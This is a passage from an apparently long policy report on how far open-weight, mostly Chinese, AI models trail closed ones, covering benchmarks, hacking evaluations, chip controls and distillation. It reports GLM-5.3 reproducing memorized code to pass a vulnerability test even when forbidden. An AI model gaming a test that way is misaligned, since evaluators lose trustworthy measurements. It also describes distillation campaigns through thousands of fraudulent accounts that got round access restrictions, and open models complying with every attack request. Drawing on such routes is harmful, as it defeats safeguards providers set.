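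Governments could also regulate the companies that host models. A strong model needs expensive machines, so many companies rent the machines or pay a provider to run the model. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. Lawfare reports that the idea of making such providers liable for the Chinese models they host is circulating. If officials did this, Airbnb would probably lose access to those models even if officials took no action against Airbnb itself. Larger companies could move the models to their own servers, but smaller ones might have to accept a foreign host or pay more for an American model. The rule would therefore favour firms that already own the necessary machines.

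If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American companies could not pay it for its own service or work with it on a new product, and Amazon might stop offering Kimi for fear of penalties. People who had downloaded the weights would still have them. The lost income could delay Moonshot's next model, much as the denial of uranium delayed the Soviet Union, and the length of the delay would be just as hard to estimate in advance.

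Washington has put most of its effort into controlling future models by restricting chips. The chip rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that would give companies owned in China or other embargoed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear that buyers will pass chips on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without the usual notice and comment.

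Early opinions suggest that the rule could slow the development of new Chinese models. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes a Shanghai investor, Bob Chen, who told AFP that the chip rule and American defences against distillation amounted to a short-term "total lockdown". In the same report, the founder of a Chinese education company said that firms building products on existing models had hardly noticed. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could widen through 2027, but adds that DeepSeek's V4-Pro already runs on Huawei chips. These forecasts come from people with interests in the outcome and were made within weeks of the rule, but they fit the expectation that it would affect making models more than running them.

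Private use of open-weight models is the hardest for governments to regulate. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, sent 60% of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. The House staff warn that such figures could "drastically understate" real use, because a company that runs a model on its own machines leaves no record with OpenRouter or anyone else. A disclosure rule would depend on those companies reporting their own use.

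Restrictions are also difficult to apply to modified copies. Anysphere made its own programming model by further training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and sells it under an American name. A government that wanted to keep Chinese models out of American software would have to decide how much further training makes a Chinese model American, then find the models that failed the test. If a developer downloaded the weights a year earlier, changed them and kept the result in-house, there would be no supplier who could tell an inspector where they came from.

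## How far open models trail the most capable closed ones

A government with early access to the best closed models keeps that advantage only until an open model catches up. Estimates of how long this takes in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from researchers using different tests and different criteria for when one model has caught up with another.

### Lag and gap

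Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems, software repairs or simulated break-ins. The scores give two measures of how far open models trail closed ones. The gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open one on a given day. The lag is the number of months since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. On a chart of scores over time, the gap is the vertical distance between the closed and open lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

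The gap in scores and the lag in time can change separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a general index. On that index, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 points. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scores 157.7, so the gap was about six points. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5, so closed models had passed Kimi's level at least five months before its release. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The gap grew to almost eight points, but the lag grew by only three days. The lag would keep growing by a day each day until someone released a better open model.

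An open model can trail by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. A government with access to Fable was nine points ahead of one relying on GLM-5.2, and the 3.4-month lag did not show how long an open model would need to reach 60. The lag also varies widely. In the same analysis, it was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Both figures were measured on the model's release day, when the lag is shortest.

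### Epoch's general estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over that time. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for part of 2024.

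Epoch's next estimate covered 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Epoch calls the lag slightly larger than before, but the interval for the earlier estimate includes four months. The researchers also changed their method, averaging over score levels in 2025 and over days in 2026. The two results are therefore weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

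The 2026 figures also look inconsistent with each other. Leading closed models rose from about 142 points in February 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. At that rate they would need

8 ÷ 15 = 0.53 years, or 6.4 months,

to gain 8 points. Epoch reports four months.

The difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Scores depend partly on which test results are included, so Epoch recalculates them many times, each time from a random draw of its benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. A model that is probably a little worse can therefore pass. Four months at 15 points a year is 5 points, so the rule in effect removes about 3 points from the 8-point gap. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the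 average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months from the simple division.

Six months is the better single estimate of how long a closed lead lasted on this index, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data. The rule also makes it easier for an open model to pass when scores are noisier, so a less reliable index would give a shorter lag.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the newest count, measures how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The 84-day difference is a rough estimate of how far a Chinese decision to stop publishing models could set everyone else back. If Kimi were unavailable and no other open model came closer than Ergo, the lag would almost double, to nearly six months.

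Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute used outside data to put it at four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over two years. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. A test from 2023 may no longer separate strong models from each other, while one from 2026 can be so hard that every 2023 model scores near the bottom and their ranking depends heavily on chance.

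### Public tests and private tests

Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can read the questions and often the answers. A developer can train on them by accident, because copies end up in text collected from the internet. A developer can also adjust a model until it does well on them. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability does. A private benchmark, whose questions the tester keeps secret, is harder to prepare for.

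Epoch AI writes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. It warns that its figures may understate the lag as a result. In a 2026 comparison of seventeen benchmarks, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Some benchmarks of each kind lacked results for important models, so those figures depend on judgements about which comparisons were fair.

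The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, tested the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two programming tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had described its model as lying between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

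Secrecy may not explain all of that difference. PortBench tasks take longer than fixing one fault, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at long tasks. Scores also bunch together near the top on easier tests. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 got 97.8% and GPT-5.5 got 98.7%, which is little evidence of which model is better at mathematics. Private tests can also understate a model's ability. Testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model through an outside host, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

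Memorization can also distort tests that use public material. The security company Irregular planted weaknesses in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, which an attacker facing unfamiliar software could not do. In separate tests, the model reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorized code, so this weakens public tests in general and doesn't by itself show that open models look better than they are.

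Results on private tests are more relevant to a government that wants to know how long its advantage will last, because the answers to its own problems are not on the internet. Ability also varies by subject, and a general index averages over these differences. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

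### Hacking ability

Governments have focused most on models' hacking ability, and their own institutes have measured it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from work for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with more than ten years' experience. AISI also used simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

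On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, at all four levels. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

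Four measurements of GLM-5.2 from June and July 2026 show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Closed model at the same level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis general index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, including private tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
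| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

CAISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 was also level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. The American and British institutes therefore agree on the four-month gap for hacking, though their tests were not identical.

The open models' lower prices complicate these comparisons. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help if the weaker model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not on tasks it can never complete. DeepSeek got less far into The Last Ones than older closed models did.

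In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its index of hacking ability, trailed the most capable closed models by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The index draws on about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that they mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, which is code that turns a software weakness into a working attack, and give less weight to finding the weakness.

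Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 suggested a shorter lag. It used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 weaknesses in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so on this test an open model took about four months to come close. AISI had said in July that its figures could not show whether open models would repeat the sudden improvement it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For this one skill, GLM-5.3 seems to have nearly done so. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was warning about the release of GLM-5.3, so it had some reason to stress how close the model was to Mythos Preview. Epoch's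 broader index is better evidence on hacking as a whole.

The measured lag also depends on whether "release" means the launch of a service or the publication of the weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a service and held back the weights for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In such cases, measuring the lag to the launch date understates how long people had to wait for a copy they could keep.

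### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the previous best open model and the leading American closed models. It reports the gaps in cyber capability but does not give a lag in months.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
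|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| V8 weaknesses for which the model gained full control | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | not given | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

The 76% average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, from crashing the browser to taking control of it, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without a complete exploit. A model that succeeded on 5% of such tasks would still fail all 41 about one time in eight, so zero out of 41 doesn't prove that Kimi K3 could never have built a complete exploit. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also recorded no verified solution on its hardest tasks. It did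 find Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 and more reliable over long attacks.

The single complete attack on The Last Ones is the most important result for judging whether closed developers still have a capability that open models lack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model had completed a simulated company attack from beginning to end. By July, four closed models had completed The Last Ones, and so had a model whose weights were days from publication. The simulated network had no defenders, no alarms and a deliberately built route through it, so the result applies only to small, badly protected organisations that the attacker already has a way into.

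The test has other limits. Because of how Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and their overall rating of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with the companies' filters switched off to measure the most those models could do, whereas ordinary customers get the filtered versions.

That second limit affects who the gap applies to. An intelligence agency that can persuade or order a company to remove the filters has roughly the advantage that the institutes measured. A private person who wants help with an attack, or with legitimate research that looks like one, may get less from a closed model that refuses than from a weaker open model that complies. Kimi K3 complied with requests for every kind of attack in the tests, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks.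 In hacking, citizens who use open models can therefore be further behind their government than behind the best service they can buy.

### What a lag is worth

Four months can be a small advantage or a large one, depending on how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose that some ability doubles every D months, for example the length of a programming task that a model can finish. After t months the leader's ability is its starting value times 2^(t/D). A follower on the same path but L months behind has the ability that the leader had at t − L. Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

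2^(L/D).

The starting value and the date cancel out, so only the lag and the doubling time matter.

| Lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 7 months | 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |

If the leader's models could finish a sixteen-hour task, the best open model could finish an eight-hour task in the first case but only a one-hour task in the third, although the lag would be four months in both. This is why people worry that a short lead could become decisive if AI systems start to speed up AI research. In the last row, the followers speed up as much as the leader, so the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time and the advantage stays at 2. Whether that would happen depends on how open developers catch up.

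The formula applies only to abilities that can double. Benchmark percentages cannot, since they stop at 100, and neither can Epoch's points, so the formula does not apply to the 8-point gap. It also assumes that growth is steady and that the follower retraces the leader's path. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen from two closed models in a single month, and just after such a jump the true advantage is larger than the formula gives.

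Being twice as able also doesn't necessarily make a model twice as powerful. If a job needs only a fixed level of ability, such as translating leaflets or summarising a budget, the leader's advantage disappears once an open model reaches that level. In a contest, such as attacking and defending a network, relative ability still matters. The formula also leaves out the number of copies each side can run.

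### Models that outsiders cannot measure

All these measurements count the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to outside testers. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results to score, and warns that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Because the measurements leave out models that a company keeps for its own staff, an open model can seem four months behind the frontier when it is much further behind the best model in existence.

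The dates for OpenAI's o3 give some idea of the size of the error. Epoch's table lists 20 December 2024 as the model's first publication date and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version Epoch tested. The 117 days between them are about as long as Epoch's average lag for 2026. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, so not all of that time may count as a lead. Still, OpenAI had some form of o3 nearly four months before its customers did, and longer counting the time before the announcement.

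If a government's executive branch gets a model before the public does, the period of early access adds to its lead over people who depend on open weights. The 30 days possible under the voluntary American testing framework would turn a four-month lead into five months. With a four-month doubling time, its advantage would rise from 2 times to 2.4 times. If officials had a model for 117 days before its release, as OpenAI had o3, the lead would be nearly eight months and the advantage almost 4 times. If the model were never released, no public measurement would show the lead.

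Officials already use models that the public cannot. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected partners, with the company's filters turned off. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5 beat it by 70% to 66% on a set of hacking puzzles. A government with private access to one company's best model would therefore have had a clear lead over everyone else in building exploits, but little or no lead in some other skills.

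Access to a model for testing is narrower than access for intelligence work. The company usually runs the model on its own machines, can see how much the testers use it, and has had it longer than they have. Pre-release access gives a government's executive branch a lead over citizens and foreign governments, but not over the company.

Foreign governments may also have private access, and public charts omit unreleased models from both China and the United States. Washington's lead over Beijing could therefore be longer or shorter than the six-month gap on Epoch's index.

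## How a frontier capability gets copied

Open models trail closed ones by only months because rivals have several ways to copy a new capability. A rival can train its own model with published methods, or wait until the same training becomes cheaper. It can train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). It can also hire people who built the stronger model, or steal the weights. An executive branch that wanted to keep a capability to itself would need a different power to block each route.

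| Route | What the follower needs | What an executive would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| Training with known methods | Chips, data and a skilled team | Scientific publication and the sale of chips |
| Waiting for cheaper training | Time and some chips | Chips, since better methods can appear in any country |
| Distillation | The stronger model's answers | Who uses the service, including through resellers |
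| Hiring researchers | Money and attractive work | Job contracts, visas and secrecy laws |
| Stealing weights | An insider or a way into the owner's computers | Security inside the companies |

### Published methods and the people who know them

Knowing that something can be done helps others to copy it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first man did. One of his examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public. Another is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and within months several laboratories had their own reasoning models, some trained with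 several times less computing.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, but others move from smaller laboratories to richer ones. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. For these reasons Ho doubts that the spread of ideas alone could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a follower that learned a rival's methods on release day might need three months to train a model with them.

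To block these routes, a president would need something like the 1946 rule on Restricted Data, applied to AI methods. It would not bind researchers in Hangzhou, and American laboratories would lose some of the open exchange they benefit from. Keeping foreign researchers out of American laboratories would be easier, but some of them would then work for competitors.

### What DeepSeek copied and what it worked out

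DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. DeepSeek took from o1 the idea of a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had not published how to train such a model, so DeepSeek had to develop its own method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes that method.

They started from V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had trained only to predict text. They gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it write 16 answers to each. A program checked the answers and gave each one a reward. The team then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely, using this score for each answer:

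(reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question. The recipe therefore works only on a base model that is already right sometimes. Most of the difficulty lies in building such a base, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*.

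The team's first experiment used no human-written reasoning, and the model's score on a hard American school math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so the team added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to make R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for o1. OpenAI's model scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and on recalling obscure facts (47% to 30%).

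DeepSeek may also have copied some of OpenAI's text. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They accept that V3-Base may have learned from these answers indirectly, but say they didn't deliberately add any in the last phase of its training. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation after the release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Just Security concludes that Chinese efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", and cites accusations that American companies made in February 2026. Those accusations are weak evidence about R1, which DeepSeek had released a year earlier. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% came from rewards given by a checking program, so copying OpenAI's answers doesn't easily explain it, although a base model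 that had read such answers may have had an easier start.

### What R1 cost

When *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That left out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. Including V3 makes the final training runs about twenty times as expensive, according to DeepSeek figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

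| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| First experiment (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Epoch AI had estimated similar figures for V3 in January 2025 from the amount of training text and the speed of the chips, and found no sign that DeepSeek was hiding costs. Its estimate for R1's additional training, about $1 million, was more than three times DeepSeek's later figure because Epoch had to guess how many answers the model generated. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text with about eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3, and V3 looked like the stronger model.

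These totals cover only the runs that produced the finished models, not salaries, overhead or experiments. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Experiments usually use more computing than the final run, as Epoch AI found at three companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, but while MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, Z.ai's doesn't.

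The final training run cost roughly $6 million, but the laboratory already had thousands of chips, a trained staff and years of its own work to draw on. A newcomer would pay far more. Export controls did not prevent the run because Nvidia had delivered the H800 chips before the American restrictions on them took effect.

### What has happened since R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and training recipe, and several other Chinese companies then released open models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as one reason for changing its mind.

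Followers have stayed close to the leaders on public tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the model rivalled the American flagships on key benchmarks, though it was still well behind in hacking.

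Copying also goes from China to the United States. The American company Thinking Machines used models including China's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model to the same level with less computing. The amount needed falls each year by a factor of about 3, about 6, or between 16 and 60, according to different estimates published in 2025 and 2026.

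All such estimates compare the computing used to train models that reached the same score at different dates. The figure of 3 used by Davidson and colleagues matches an earlier Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. The study's range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The range of 16 to 60 comes from Aaron Scher, who looked in late 2025 at models from 2023 onwards. For each score on a general index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least computing. The median line gave a reduction of 16 times a year, and a weighted average gave 60. He called the analysis quick, and his forecast for the next year ran from 2 to 200 times.

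Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. Epoch's older study covered only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures also include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any distillation, as well as gains from training a model to do well on the tests in the index. His higher rates may be a better measure of what followers can achieve than of progress in methods.

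If a training run costs C today and the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year, reaching the same level after t years costs

C ÷ r^t,

as long as the price of an hour on a chip stays the same. Take a run that costs $300 million, which is a plausible figure for a leading model:

| Yearly saving | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $300 million | $100 million | $33 million |
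| 6 times | $300 million | $50 million | $8.3 million |

If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, large companies and some governments could afford the run after two years. At 6 times a year, a well-funded start-up could too. At 60 times, the run would cost $83,000 after two years, which is hard to believe, so the highest rates probably cannot last long for any fixed level of ability. These figures exclude cheaper chips, which would lower them, and the cost of experiments, which would raise them.

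The formula also gives the wait for a follower that has less computing. If the leader used g times as much as the follower can afford, the follower needs

log g ÷ log r years

to reach the same level. A follower with a tenth of the computing would wait 25 months at a rate of 3, 15 months at 6, 10 months at 16 and 7 months at 60. Epoch AI's rough guess is that o1 took ten times as much computing as R1, yet DeepSeek matched it within months. New techniques may be especially wasteful at first, which would make reasoning an unusually easy capability to copy cheaply. But the general lag of four to six months is also shorter than any of these waits, so followers probably either have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing for their final runs or get help from another route, such as distillation.

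An executive could not stop foreign researchers from finding better methods, so it would have to rely on restricting their access to chips. By the same formula, a control that cut a foreign laboratory's computing to a third would delay it by a year if methods became three times as efficient each year, and by about seven months if they became six times as efficient. To delay the laboratory for longer, the executive would have to keep tightening the controls.

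### The accusations of distillation

Distillation is a common practice. A developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the answers and fine-tunes a weaker model on them, or uses the strong model to grade the weaker one's attempts. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 examples. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

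In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well in a letter to US senators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main target |
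|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censored versions of political answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Use of tools, programming, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming by AI agents |
| Alibaba (April to June 2026) | 28.8 million | Not reported |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories bought access from resellers, who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This would give a laboratory trying to catch up the kind of text that R1's makers had obtained through trial and error. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

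OpenAI made similar claims in a letter to a House committee on 12 February 2026, and described Chinese companies using third-party services to get round its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now traced campaigns to seven laboratories, but that nobody has said how much of China's progress depends on these campaigns.

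Beijing rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to contain Chinese companies. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who called the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry". In the same article, Austin Horng-En Wang of the research organisation RAND suggests that Anthropic timed its accusations to build a case against Chinese chip purchases. Computer Weekly notes that American AI companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

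Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the laboratories, and in some cases to particular employees, through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records. Outsiders can't check most of this. It is easier to accept that large-scale distillation happened than Anthropic's further claim that Chinese progress rests "in significant part" on it. Anthropic's argument about chips depends on that further claim. It argues that chip controls are working and that distillation hides their effect, so even a fast-improving Chinese model would not count against the controls. To test how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, researchers would need to know how well the same models would have done without Claude's answers.

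### How much distillation shortens the lag

No study has measured the lag with and without distillation, but Ho has collected evidence on how much computing it saves. Distillation cut the computing needed for a given score several times over on science questions and by a factor of a hundred or more on an easier set of mathematics problems, so a narrow benchmark can exaggerate its value. Much of the ability can survive in a smaller model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, which scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself. The smallest distilled version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%.

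Ho's broader evidence is weaker. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. Voters who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model does worse on some other tests. Ho concludes that distillation probably lets a follower use several times less computing, but not ten times less, and calls the evidence weak.

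The amount of data collected also matters. DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 used around 4 billion tokens. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion from Claude, more than enough to improve a model noticeably. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were about as long as MiniMax's, they came to only about 1 billion tokens, which alone could hardly explain DeepSeek's progress. That campaign may have served narrower purposes, such as grading, or been one of several, not all of which Anthropic detected.

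If distillation cuts the computing a follower needs to a third, the formula above makes it worth 12 months at a threefold yearly saving and about 7 months at a sixfold one. The lag might roughly double or triple if distillation stopped and followers found nothing to replace it. That is a rough upper estimate, because followers would train more by trial and error, as DeepSeek did. Capable followers already have to do some of this, because answers copied from another model don't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes across many kinds of task. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, written from an investor's viewpoint, credits distillation with closing the costly last gap between a strong base model and the frontier, and China's researchers and base models with much of the rest.

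To block distillation, an executive branch would have to make companies verify every customer and every reseller's customers, in many countries. Companies have a commercial reason to do some of this themselves. Anthropic has already made its most advanced model less capable when people use it to improve someone else's model, according to Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. But Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations from legitimate accounts, which checks on new customers would not catch. The surest method is to withhold the model from the public, but the company then gives up the income that pays for the next one.

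### Stolen weights

A follower cannot distil a model that outsiders have never been allowed to use, but could still get it by stealing the weights. The American accusations of 2026 concern answers from public services, not stolen weights. However, weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online for anyone to download.

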